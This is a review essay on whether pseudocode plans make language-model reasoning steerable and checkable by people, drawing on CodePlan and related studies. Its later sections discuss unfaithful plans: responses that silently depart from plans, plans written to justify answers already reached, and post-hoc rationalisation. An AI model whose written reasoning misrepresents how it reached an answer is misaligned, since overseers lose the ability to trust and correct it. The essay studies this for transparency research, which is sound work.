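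Code may also be good training material for reasons unrelated to planning. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments, fine-tuning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on many altered versions of the same code and testing them on general knowledge, maths and coding. Changes to the code's structure or layout, such as removing all spaces, generally did more harm than changes to names, keywords or comments. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code for tasks other than writing code, while step-by-step prose generally did worst.

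This fits CodePlan's result and suggests that explicit structure helps a model learn. But code with misleading comments or nonsense keywords stayed competitive. Waheed and colleagues suggest that models pick up on regular surface patterns that remain after these changes. If so, part of the benefit of pseudocode may come from its regular appearance rather than the logic it expresses. The researchers varied only the training data and did not ask models to write plans before answering.

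The tasks differ as well. Many of Tong and colleagues' problems need long, exact calculations, and the models often had the right method but made mistakes in applying it, which a clearer outline does little to fix. Wen and colleagues wanted to focus on planning, so they left the most calculation-heavy parts of one benchmark out of CodePlan's maths tests. Tong and colleagues also asked for complete programs, which need more detail than a plan.

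Low scores are unlikely to be the main explanation, although very low scores can hide a real difference. All three conditions scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, but those ten make up only about a tenth of the problems. On the arithmetic tasks, where the models got nearly half the answers right, simulated code was still just one point ahead of prose.

Finally, the trained models are old and small, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger models on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose and 41.4% with simulated code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% with prose and 73.4% with simulated code, but the code score covers only 158 answers, compared with 330 for prose. If the missing answers count as wrong, prose leads by 50% to 33%.

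"No plan" is also getting harder to define. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out that a model asked for a direct answer may reason in writing anyway. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought when the baseline asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced one. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. Such a model may plan before it writes the requested pseudocode, so the visible plan could improve its answer less.

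### Why higher accuracy is weak evidence of control

If a model trained to write pseudocode plans gets six more questions right in every hundred, the plans may have guided those answers, but there are other possible explanations. Writing any extra text gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer, and a plan may help just by mentioning the right quantities. The training might also have improved the model in ways that would remain without the plan. Wen and colleagues do not report testing their trained models with the plans removed.

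Experiments with deliberately broken reasoning show that a model can answer correctly even when its working is invalid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial maths problems whose worked solutions a program can check step by step. They gave one model working from unrelated problems. It still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but it never produced valid working. Most of its correct answers were on short problems, and on problems longer than those in training it did little better than always guessing zero.

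A milder change did little harm. A model trained with about a tenth of the working scrambled produced no working that passed the checks, yet it scored 60.1% on the longest problems, against 58.0% for a model trained on correct working. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and Palod, 2025) likewise found that models trained on corrupted working performed about as well as those trained on correct working, and better on unfamiliar tasks.

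These results show that training on written reasoning can raise accuracy even when a person could not use that reasoning to steer the answer. Puduppully and colleagues caution that the results don't make written reasoning useless, since a model may reason internally while writing something invalid. The results also don't show that CodePlan's models ignore their plans.

Accuracy tests can also penalise a model for following its plan. If someone edits the courier plan to choose the fastest, a benchmark whose answer key still has C will mark a model wrong for following the edit and answering D, but give full marks to one that ignores it. A model that detects a flaw in its own plan and answers by another method without saying so will also score higher, but its plan becomes a worse guide to what it will do.

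Changing the content of the plan is a more informative test. When St Sauver gave LLaDA plans with the wrong strategy, accuracy fell by 16.3 points. Changing the numbers in the plans lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, perhaps because the model could take the correct numbers from the question. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its answer over repeated passes, so models that write one word after another may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a person might be able to edit the plan to change the model's method, but not the figures it uses. Confirming this would require checking whether the new wrong answers were the ones that the wrong strategies led to.

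## How much of the answer does a plan fix?

Editing a plan can steer only the parts of the response that the plan determines. The step "choose the cheapest suitable courier" determines which courier the model should name, but "write the courier a friendly letter" leaves almost all of the wording to the model. One way to estimate how much a plan determines is to measure how much easier the response is to predict when the model has the plan.

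### The log-loss figures

Wen and colleagues measured this on 10,000 examples from CodePlan's training data. The figures are log-losses, so lower means easier to predict:

| Kind of plan | Writing the plan | Writing the response | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Prose | 0.351 | 0.337 | 0.688 |
| Pseudocode | 0.237 | 0.347 | 0.580 |

Either kind of plan roughly halves the loss on the response. The paper gives no unit, but the figures must be averages per token, because the loss of 0.689 without a plan would otherwise mean that the model had a 50% chance of reproducing the entire response word for word. As averages, they mean that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 50% without a plan and 71% with either kind.

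The prose plan does slightly better on the response, at 0.337 against 0.347 for the pseudocode plan (lower is better). By this measure, pseudocode does not constrain the response more than prose does, and its only advantage is that it is easier for the model to write.

Even that advantage is uncertain, because an average per token favours text full of predictable tokens. The colon and the indentation after an if-statement are almost certain, so they pull the average down without making the plan's content any easier to choose. The cost of a whole plan is the average multiplied by the length. If pseudocode plans were about one and a half times as long as prose plans, the two would cost the same, and Wen and colleagues don't report how long the prose plans were. The printed totals have a similar problem, since they add averages over texts of different lengths. (The pseudocode figures also add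 up to 0.584 and not 0.580, which makes no practical difference.)

The halving is suspiciously large. By the inequality behind the training objective, a plan can't lower a single model's loss on the response by more than the model's loss on the plan. Plans average 45.7 in length and responses 134.7. If those are token counts, the total loss on a pseudocode plan is about 11 (0.237 × 45.7), but the loss on the response falls by about 46 (0.342 × 134.7). The drop can exceed the limit only because the "no plan" figure presumably comes from a separately trained model. Most of the drop must therefore come from some other difference between the models, not from information in the plan.

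The averages are also a poor measure of how well a plan fixes the final answer, which may be one token among more than a hundred. Suppose a plan left the model with a 50% chance of naming the right courier but fixed the rest of the response equally well. That would add about 0.005 to the average loss on a response of typical length, or half the gap between prose and pseudocode. A plan could therefore make a response much more predictable by fixing its vocabulary and the order of its explanation, without determining the answer.

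The annotator had seen the response when it wrote each plan, so a low loss shows only that the two texts share information. The figures can't show what would happen if a person changed the plan.

### What the notation settles and what it leaves open

Suppose a model has to summarise the research on a medical question, and writes this plan:

```
kept = []
for source in sources:
    if is_relevant(source):
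        kept.append(source)
return summarise(kept)
```

The code requires the model to consider every source and select only those that pass the test before it writes the summary from them. It also names the selected sources `kept`, so a reader can ask the model to list them before it summarises them.

But the plan does not define `is_relevant`. It might mean that the source mentions the disease, or that it reports a trial in people. With ten sources, the code is consistent with all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections. A reader may approve the plan with one meaning in mind while the model applies another.

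*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) builds a method around undefined functions of this kind. A model writes a program, and Python runs it line by line. When Python reaches a line it can't run, the model supplies the result and Python carries on. In one example, the question is how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program loops over the objects, calls `is_fruit` on each and adds up the quantities of those that count as fruit. The published answer is 7, which leaves out the pepper, but the same code would give 8 under the botanical definition of fruit, which includes peppers.

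Accuracy can depend heavily on these functions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, Li and colleagues' method scored 84% with an OpenAI model of the time. When Python had to run the whole program without the model's help, the score fell to 48%, and the method failed almost every task that wasn't algorithmic. On tasks that mainly involved language, the full method did about as well as chain-of-thought. Code didn't help with one task that Li and colleagues single out, judging whether a small change to a name made it funny.

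A plan can restrict the form of a judgement but leave the judgement to the model. *Imprompt* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) presents a small programming language for writing prompts. Its main example is a program that assesses whether a use of copyrighted material is fair use. The model first judges whether the new work is "highly transformative", and must reply true or false. If the reply is true, a second judgement, on whether the commercial harm is negligible, decides between "Likely Fair Use" and "Borderline Case". If it is false, the model judges whether the work is clearly parody or critique.

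The branches specify exactly what follows from each judgement. If a work is not transformative but is clearly parody, for example, the program prints nothing, which may be an oversight. But two lawyers could follow the program correctly and reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what "highly transformative" means. Requiring a true-or-false answer doesn't resolve that disagreement. Wu and colleagues point out that their language would even accept a program in which the question "Which day of the week is it?" must be answered true or false.

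They also caution against assuming that a model will carry out a prompt's commands in the right order. When a program goes to the model as a single prompt, the program's branches and loops mainly express what the user wants.

Since functions like `is_relevant` have no definition, the model has to infer what they do from their names. If the function were called `f1`, the plan would have the same structure, but the model would have almost no way to tell what the function was for. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) found that models did better with a formal language when its vocabulary consisted of natural words instead of invented ones, which is some evidence that they rely on familiar words as well as formal rules. Models also struggled with conditions that had more layers of arithmetic and logic, and one extra layer cut one measure of success from 9% to 4%. A model can therefore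 fail to apply a condition correctly even when the condition is exact.

The amount that a plan settles depends heavily on the task. In the courier problem, "arrives within three days" and "has insurance" are each true or false for every row of the table. Together with the prices, the plan leaves only one correct answer, and a reader can tell whether the model reached it. Compare a plan for a letter of apology:

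```
draft = write_apology(complaint)
if too_formal(draft):
    draft = soften(draft)
```

Thousands of letters would fit this plan. If a person changed `soften` to `shorten`, they could check the result by counting words, but if they changed it to `make_warmer`, they would have to judge whether the new letter was warmer, and the model might already have classified the old one as warm enough. In a case like this, the if-statement adds little to the sentence "don't be too formal".

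Lawyers have long dealt with words that leave room for judgement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two of their remedies for rules that people write for AI systems in ordinary language. One gives the model a strategy for interpreting a rule, and the other rewrites the rule to make it less ambiguous. Both showed early promise. The author of a pseudocode plan could do the same, either by adding a comment that explains how to judge relevance or by writing a definition:

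```
def is_relevant(source):
    return source.year >= 2020 and reports_human_trial(source)
```

The date condition is now exact. `reports_human_trial` still requires judgement, but much less than `is_relevant` did. Someone who disagrees with the criterion can change a specific line.

### Choosing the level of detail

CodePlan's plans are short by design, so they leave out a lot of the answer. Longer plans could specify more, but a plan that specified everything would be as long as the answer and no easier to read.

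One of Cao and colleagues' shopping examples shows how much a short plan can leave out. The agent had to buy a clear glass bathroom wall lamp with two lights for under $120. Its plan had four steps: search for the lamp, click on the selected item, select the two-light size and buy. The plan didn't specify how to choose among the search results. The agent looked through the page, chose a suitable lamp partway down and earned the full reward. A rival agent without such a plan took the first lamp listed and scored 0.66, but it could have followed the same four steps and still bought that lamp.

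More detailed plans don't necessarily give better results, though. Cao and colleagues also trained agents on plans in executable code, which were longer than the pseudocode plans. On household tasks, pseudocode did better for all four models, in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms. For Mistral-7B in familiar rooms, the average reward was 75.0 with pseudocode, 61.4 with executable code and 72.1 with no plan. Cao and colleagues think executable plans are harder to write correctly, and that their extra text distracts the agent later.

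Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, varied the detail of pseudocode more directly. They gave a model the description of a programming problem and a test input, and asked it to predict the correct output. The model first wrote pseudocode for solving the problem, then worked through it in words. They tried three levels of detail and two ways of working through the pseudocode: simulating it step by step, or using a shorter format with three steps. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in per cent, was:

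| Pseudocode | Step by step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most detailed | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Medium | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| Most abstract | 25.1 | 35.0 |

Abstract pseudocode has both the best and the worst score in Han and colleagues' table, so the results don't support their conclusion that medium or abstract pseudocode "consistently outperforms" the most detailed kind. Abstract pseudocode may give a model too little detail for step-by-step simulation, but enough for a short explanation of the main idea. If so, the right amount of detail depends on what the model does with the plan next.

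The differences may also be too small to mean much. Han and colleagues state that this table covers 442 problems, but the 34.4% score also appears in their results for a subset of only 76, where a three-point gap would be two or three problems. On that subset, the model scored 34.0% without any pseudocode, so the medium version barely helped. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether people could read the three versions or whether the model followed them.

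In one of their examples, a single missing detail can change the answer. A program may swap two numbers in a list if they differ by no more than a given limit, and must produce the smallest possible ordering. The pseudocode correctly groups the numbers that can trade places, sorts each group, and puts the sorted numbers back in the group's positions, but it doesn't say to fill those positions from left to right. A model that worked through the pseudocode in words assumed that order and got the right answer, but when a model turned the pseudocode into Python, the program filled the positions in the order it had found them. Given the list 1, 5, 3 and a limit of 2, it would return 1, 5, 3 instead of 1, 3, 5.

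A more detailed line would have prevented this mistake. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) asks for pseudocode that is detailed enough to be straightforward to turn into a program. This moves most of the difficult decisions into the pseudocode, where a person could inspect them. However, the model must then make those decisions earlier, often before it has worked through any of the problem, and each decision adds a line that could be wrong. With a less detailed plan, the model can still find a better method while writing the response, as in CodePlan's page-numbering example.

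A plan doesn't need the same level of detail throughout. *Code Semantic Zooming* (Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su, 2025) lets programmers expand or collapse parts of a pseudocode description of their software. Only the loops and branches follow a formal grammar, and the steps and conditions remain in ordinary language. For example, one line of the pseudocode for a version of the sliding-tile game 2048 specifies that the computer plays automatically, but not which algorithm it uses. A programmer can ask for more detail on that line, edit the expanded version and have a coding agent update the program.

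All 26 students in their user study expanded the pseudocode at least once, many of them to check how the computer chose its next move, which the short version could hide. Expanding the steps that hide a choice is probably more useful for steering a model than making the whole plan longer. The medical summary needs a careful definition of `is_relevant`, because the selection of sources could change its conclusion, but it doesn't need a detailed procedure for adding a source to a list.

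## Can people check pseudocode more easily than prose?

Wen and colleagues call their plans human-readable but did not test them on readers. They had to read plans themselves, though, to sort the model's failures into types. They publish one example of each of three types and describe the plan as correct in two of them, but both of those plans contain a mistake. One is the plan that counts sentences when the user asked about words. The other should join the last letters of "Nguyec5n Danish Aminta Javon". It defines a correct function but applies it to "Ofe Aliza Betzy Rohan", the names from a different question.

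The wrong names may come from a slip in preparing the paper rather than from the model. Either way, the method's designers overlooked a mistake in a plan of about ten lines, though they might have overlooked it in prose too. Researchers have to give people the same content in both pseudocode and prose to find out whether the notation matters.

### A test with planted mistakes

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, came close to doing this. They recruited 129 students from two American universities and excluded four whose answering times were suspiciously short or long. Each of the remaining 125 checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted mistake, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confusion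 of units. The students had to decide whether each solution was right and identify the faulty step if it wasn't.

Each student saw all ten solutions in one of four formats. One group read a plain chain-of-thought. The other three groups used interactive pages that showed the problem and a summary of its facts beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps. One interactive format kept the prose. Another used pseudocode, with one line for each step and a panel showing the current value of each variable. The last drew the solution as a graph, with arrows from each quantity to the results that depend on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated all the versions from a single tagged copy of each solution, so the steps should have been the same in every format.

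One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. With a unit mistake, a pseudocode solution might look like this:

```
width = 10 * 6          # 60 inches
length = 20 * 6         # 120 inches
area = width * length   # 7,200 square feet
```

The prose version would be "The width is 60 inches and the length is 120 inches, so the area is 7,200 square feet." The correct answer is 50 square feet. In both versions the reader has to notice that the units changed, and nothing in the code marks the change.

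The results were:

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. A format could also have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues used nine wrong solutions and one correct one to cover all nine kinds of mistake in 20 to 30 minutes, since a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions. But with only one correct solution per student, the experiment provides little evidence about how often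 students reject correct solutions.

The second column is more informative because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who guessed would usually pick the wrong step. Students with interactive pseudocode found the faulty step 14 percentage points more often than students with plain text.

### How much of the gain comes from the notation?

Almost all of that improvement also appeared when the solution stayed in prose. Students were 13.2 points better at finding the faulty step with interactive text than with plain text, and pseudocode added only another 0.8 points. They were also 7.1 points better at judging whether the solution was right with interactive text, and pseudocode added another 1.9.

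Even these small differences may not come from the notation. The pseudocode format had a panel of variable values that the interactive text lacked, and the interactive text, unlike the pseudocode, appeared one step at a time. The differences could also be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 31 students and 310 answers, and the margin of error on a gap between two groups would be at least six points either way. The results are therefore compatible with a modest advantage for pseudocode, a modest disadvantage, or no difference.

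Zhou and colleagues report that all three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text and did not differ significantly from one another. However, they give exactly the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, finding the faulty step and time taken. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce the same result, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes.

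One of their follow-up tests also has an impossible result, U = 300.8. U counts the pairs in which a student from one group did better than a student from the other, with a tie counting as half, so it must be a whole number or end in .5. The percentages may still be right, and a 14-point gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but someone would need to rerun the tests on the original data before relying on the claims of significance.

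The students were also checking finished solutions rather than plans. Each line of pseudocode was a calculation or an update to a variable that a student could verify with simple arithmetic. A plan contains fewer numbers and more undefined functions, such as `is_relevant` in the medical example, so a reader has to judge whether the method suits the question. The solutions probably made little use of loops and branches, which Wen and colleagues consider the main advantage of code. Pseudocode might help people more with a plan that has several branches, because prose can leave it unclear which steps belong to which case.

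Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine kinds of mistake, but each student saw only one example of each kind, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

### Structure can make checking feel easier without improving it

If the interactive formats helped mainly because they divided the reasoning into clear steps, other ways of adding structure should help too. Schröppel (2026) tested one of these in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model wrote its solutions in ordinary prose, divided into self-contained steps that each had labelled parts for the goal, premises and result. Readers could click on a statement to see which earlier ones it depended on.

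Eighty people recruited online each checked four solutions to school maths problems, two of them right and two containing mistakes the model itself had made. On a seven-point scale, people given the structured version rated it higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43) than people given a plain chain-of-thought rated theirs. But the structured group judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the plain-text group and 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

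The structure may have done some harm in this study. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured solutions correctly recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain text. This difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that structure helped people find errors. The people who felt better able to check the reasoning were, if anything, slightly worse at doing so.

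Schröppel suggests length as a possible reason. The structured responses were about three times as long as the plain ones (around 1,090 tokens against 345), partly because each step had to repeat the context a reader would need to check it. A pseudocode plan is usually much shorter than the response, so it shouldn't have this problem, but a person checking the answer still has to read the response too.

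Structure may help more with understanding the overall method. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 18 people read three pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text and two in interactive layouts. A second model had divided the reasoning in the layouts into phases and summarized each one. People then described the model's strategy, and two researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 2 without knowing which format each was based on. The median score was 1.5 with either layout and 1.0 with plain text.

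The readers may have written better descriptions partly because the layouts gave them summaries to borrow from. They were no better at judging whether the answer was right. With plain text, 17 of 18 judged correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the two layouts, though the questions were easy and left little room for improvement. Still, this is a small piece of evidence that an outline can help people recognise a strategy, which is close to what they do when they read a plan. It would apply to a prose outline as much as to pseudocode.

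### Short prose is easy to follow too

How readable pseudocode seems depends heavily on what it is compared with. Almost any outline will look readable beside raw reasoning from a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which often repeats itself and changes direction. Bhambri and colleagues had people rate four kinds of reasoning text, and the raw reasoning came last on every measure of how understandable it was. People also found it the most mentally demanding to read, rating it 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the short texts generated by an algorithm.

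The researchers also had a model summarise the raw reasoning in under 100 words of ordinary prose. Out of 5, the results for the three most relevant kinds of text were:

| Statement | Raw reasoning | Prose summary | Algorithm's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.56 |
| Readers could follow every step easily | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.84 |

Shortening the text produced most of the improvement. On the first statement, the prose summary did as well as the algorithm's text. A pseudocode plan would probably also score better than raw reasoning, but a prose plan could score just as well. A better score than raw reasoning is therefore weak evidence that code is easier to check than prose.

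The people who gave these ratings didn't have to find mistakes, and Schröppel's results show why that matters. Accuracy is also a poor guide to readability. The raw reasoning was usually the best text for training, and the algorithm's text was among the worst. Wen and colleagues chose pseudocode largely because it raised accuracy and was easy for models to learn, but neither guarantees that people will like reading it.

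### What people look for when they check

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a long chain-of-thought and explain what caused them. One user first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third searched the repetitive passages. Several complained about length and repetition. Four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises, especially when the model had corrected itself or changed direction.

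A pseudocode plan could help with some of this by giving the first user something to read straight away and using variable names to show where each result comes from. In the courier plan, a reader can see that `cheapest` works on `suitable`, which comes from the loop above. A prose plan can also do this if it names its intermediate results, but writers often use words like "these" or "the rest" instead.

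But the users also checked the model's claims against web searches and their own knowledge, and no notation can replace those checks. Pseudocode may even hide a model's expressions of doubt, which can help people find errors. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model had to find how many times a baseball player batted in the 1977 season. It gave some statistics with phrases like "I'm not sure", then later treated them as facts. One person found the problem by tracing the answer back to the uncertain statement. A pseudocode plan that stored the figure in a variable, as the New Zealand plan did with its founding date, would probably leave the doubt out. A programmer can write "unsure" in a comment, but the notation doesn't encourage it.

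Chen and colleagues then built an interactive tool that flags possible errors and draws the links between steps. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group with plain text. The tool's automatic checks found about 80% of the errors in a test set, but only 31% of the steps they flagged were wrong, so people still had to decide which warnings to believe. Some also found the diagrams hard to read when a step had many links. A pseudocode plan in which every function calls several others could be hard to follow for the same reason.

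### Readers who don't program

University students are not typical of everyone who uses a language model. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many of their students could program, or whether those who could did better with pseudocode. The average could combine very good results from programmers with poor results from everyone else.

The students rated interactive pseudocode the most engaging of the four formats. But when asked whether showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer, only 57% of the pseudocode group gave a neutral or positive answer, compared with 82% for interactive text and 97% for the graph. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the syntax may have taken extra effort for students unfamiliar with code. The rating may also be low simply because the pseudocode did not appear one step at a time.

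The faulty plan for finding the last Friday in February 2008 shows what a reader has to know. The mistake is in this line:

`last_friday = days_in_february - (days_in_february % 7)`

In Python, `%` gives the remainder after division, but someone who doesn't program could easily read it as "per cent". A prose plan would avoid this problem: "Divide the number of days in February by 7, and subtract the remainder from the number of days." Anyone can follow that instruction, but the mistake in it is just as hard to see, because the reader still has to work out whether the method is right.

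The simplest way to check the plan is to try it on an example. For February 2008 the plan gives the 28th, but a calendar shows the last Friday was the 29th. The reader can find this error from either the code or the prose.

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning*, studied this kind of checking with 20 people who had programming experience. All 20 wrote a prose plan for a programming problem. Ten also had to work through their plan on an example, recording how each step changed the variables. These ten students used the exercise to find and fix problems, and described it as tedious but worthwhile when they were unsure of their solution.

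Working through an example also seemed to change how the students wrote their plans. Their plans had about two fewer steps than the other group's, used fewer code-like words such as "if" and "while", and more often explained the purpose of a step. For example, one student wrote about finding the furthest reachable position and jumping there, while a student in the other group listed two variable updates. A reader can check an operation against its stated purpose. Pseudocode can include the purpose in a comment or a good function name, but if a plan lists only operations, the reader has to work it out.

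The study did not compare prose with pseudocode, and all its participants could program. Felder and colleagues did include seven people from outside computing and engineering, but did not report their results separately. A better experiment would recruit both programmers and non-programmers, show them plans with the same steps in prose and in pseudocode, and include mistakes in half of each. Both versions should have the same plain layout, so that colours and buttons can't affect the result. Until someone does this, a developer who expects the public to check plans has more reason to offer them in prose, or at least put a prose explanation beside the pseudocode.

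### Weaker models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for an automatic measure. Roytburg and colleagues test whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's reasoning. They take reasoning that reached the right answer, cut it off at different points, and ask the weaker model to finish the problem from each one. In the courier example, a weaker model given the first two sentences would only have to compare C and D, because those sentences already rule out A and B.

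The main score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the points where the reasoning is cut off. Suppose the model gets 20% of problems right with the first quarter of the reasoning, 40% with half, 60% with three quarters and 80% with all of it. The score is then 50%. Reasoning scores well if it helps the weaker model early. A second score measures whether the help is spread evenly through the text or concentrated in one place.

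Roytburg and colleagues applied this to about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. DeepSeek-R1 came third on the main score, even though people in Bhambri and colleagues' study had rated its reasoning the hardest to follow. The two results don't strictly conflict, because those people compared R1's reasoning with summaries and other short texts, while Roytburg and colleagues compared it with other models' reasoning. But they show that a high score doesn't guarantee that people will find a text easy to follow.

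Length is one reason why reasoning that helps a weaker model can be hard for a person to follow. The model can benefit from thousands of words of extra working, but a person may lose track or stop reading. Longer reasoning tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. R1's reasoning was among the longest and most repetitive, and ranked only tenth for how evenly its benefits were spread. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that their ranking of models stayed broadly similar after they adjusted for length, so the score doesn't measure length alone.

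Continuing an argument is also a different task from finding a mistake in it. The main score uses only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the weaker model never has to reject anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore tested separately whether weak models could tell right reasoning from wrong. On competition maths, reasoning from models with higher scores was easier to judge, and a weak model that flagged an error in it was more likely to be correct. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the knowledge to check the facts. The researchers tested no human readers, and they acknowledge that legibility may differ between models and people.

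The difference could be especially large for pseudocode. Language models see a lot of code in training, so even a small one is likely to know that `%` means a remainder. A weak model might therefore read a plan easily when many people could not. The score could also underrate plans in general, because a short plan leaves most of the working to whoever continues it, and a weak model may get the arithmetic wrong even if the plan is clear. A person with a calculator might have no trouble with the same plan.

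## Does a readable plan show how the model reached its answer?

A person can understand every line of a plan and still be wrong about how the model got its answer. One way to check is to compare an unaltered plan with the response below it. If the two disagree, the plan can't be a full account of what the model did, but even if they agree, the model may have found the answer some other way and written a plan to match.

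### Successful examples from CodePlan

Wen and colleagues publish several examples in which the model plans and then succeeds. In one, an agent in a simulated house has to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. With clearer names, the plan's search looks like this:

```
for place in places_to_check:
    observation = goto(place)
    if "closed" in observation:
        observation = open(place)
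    if "mug" in observation:
        found_mug = take("mug", place)
```

The agent went to a drawer, found it closed and moved on without opening it. It then found a mug on a countertop and finished the task. If the only mug had been in that drawer, the agent would have missed it, and a person who had read only the plan would have assumed that the agent had looked inside. The agent also departed from the plan sensibly, by ending its search when it found a mug. The loop contains no instruction to stop, so a computer running it would have kept searching the house.

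Other models often depart from their plans in this environment. Oota and colleagues used the same household benchmark with plans that weren't written in pseudocode, and only 21.5% to 27.4% of runs followed the declared plan, depending on the model.

The puzzle about multiples of 7 has a smaller mismatch. The task is to find a number C between 20 and 30 that is a multiple of 7 but not of 3. The plan searches `range(21, 30)`, which in Python stops at 29, but the response lists the multiples of 3 as 21, 24, 27 and 30. The extra 30 doesn't affect the result because it isn't a multiple of 7, and the model correctly answers 28. Still, the response loosely paraphrases the plan instead of executing it line by line. If the task had been to find the largest multiple of 3 below 30, the same slip would have produced 30 instead of the plan's 27.

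For the question about the founding of New Zealand, the response follows the plan closely, but the model had already written the answer in the plan before it began what looks like its reasoning. One step of the plan contains the question "What event is related to the country", with the Treaty of Waitangi already filled in as the result. The next step looks up the treaty's date, with 6 February 1840 also filled in. The response repeats these facts in sentences.

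The model may have used the plan to reach its answer. Writing "New Zealand" and then "Treaty of Waitangi" could have helped it find the date. Or it may have taken the date from the reference passages that Wen and colleagues supplied, then written questions that led to it. The vague wording slightly favours the second explanation. Thousands of events are "related to" New Zealand, so the question makes most sense if the model had already identified the treaty.

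### When something goes wrong

Wen and colleagues sort CodePlan's failures into three types: a flawed plan, a response that doesn't follow its plan, and a correct plan that the model carries out wrongly. They don't report how often each type occurs, so their analysis doesn't show how reliable the plans are.

In the paper's example of a correct plan carried out wrongly, the task is to join the last letters of the words in "Nguyec5n Danish Aminta Javon", which should give "nhan". The model writes that "Danish" ends in i, making "ni", then skips "Aminta" and adds the n from "Javon". Those steps give "nin", but the model's final answer is "nian". The extra a is the last letter of "Aminta", so unless the paper omitted a line of the response, the model used a letter from a step it never wrote down.

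This is also the plan with the wrong names. If the model wrote those names, it replaced them with the right ones in its response without saying so.

A response can depart from its plan, as in the word-counting example. Wen and colleagues suggest that training could make responses follow their plans more closely.

The flawed plan for the last Friday in February 2008 is a better argument for reading plans, because the response repeated the plan's faulty formula. When a plan and a response agree on a correct answer, that is weak evidence that the model followed the plan, since many methods lead to the same answer. Far fewer would produce this particular mistake, so the shared error is fairly good evidence that the model used the formula.

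### Plans written in hindsight

CodePlan's training may encourage a model to write plans that justify an answer it already has. This is an inference from how Wen and colleagues made their data, and they did not test it. Their annotator wrote each plan after seeing the finished response, so nothing prompted it to include doubts, dead ends or rejected methods. A model trained on two million such plans learns to write plans that lead straight to the answer. If it can answer a new question immediately, it may write the same kind of plan to fit that answer, and a reader could not tell that it had done so.

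*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to rationalise. The researchers added the correct answer to each prompt and asked for plausible reasoning that led to it. CodePlan's model, by contrast, has to find the answer itself. When it can't answer a question immediately, it has no answer to justify, and writing the plan may help it find one.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how a visible answer affects the reasoning that a model writes towards it. One of their measures compares the model's uncertainty about each token of the reasoning with and without the answer in view:

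average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model has written "the best courier is" and is equally likely to continue with C or D, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model is given the answer, C, its uncertainty falls to zero, and this token contributes 1 bit to the average. A high score means that the answer strongly influences the reasoning.

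Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made this score worse. The reasoning shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more, perhaps because the model had to keep track of what it was avoiding. Having the model first write a skeleton of labelled steps, such as "calculate the ratio" in place of "calculate 0.5", worked better and reduced all three of the researchers' measures of dependence on the answer. Models that learned from reasoning built on a skeleton scored up to 10 points higher than models that learned from reasoning with the answer suppressed.

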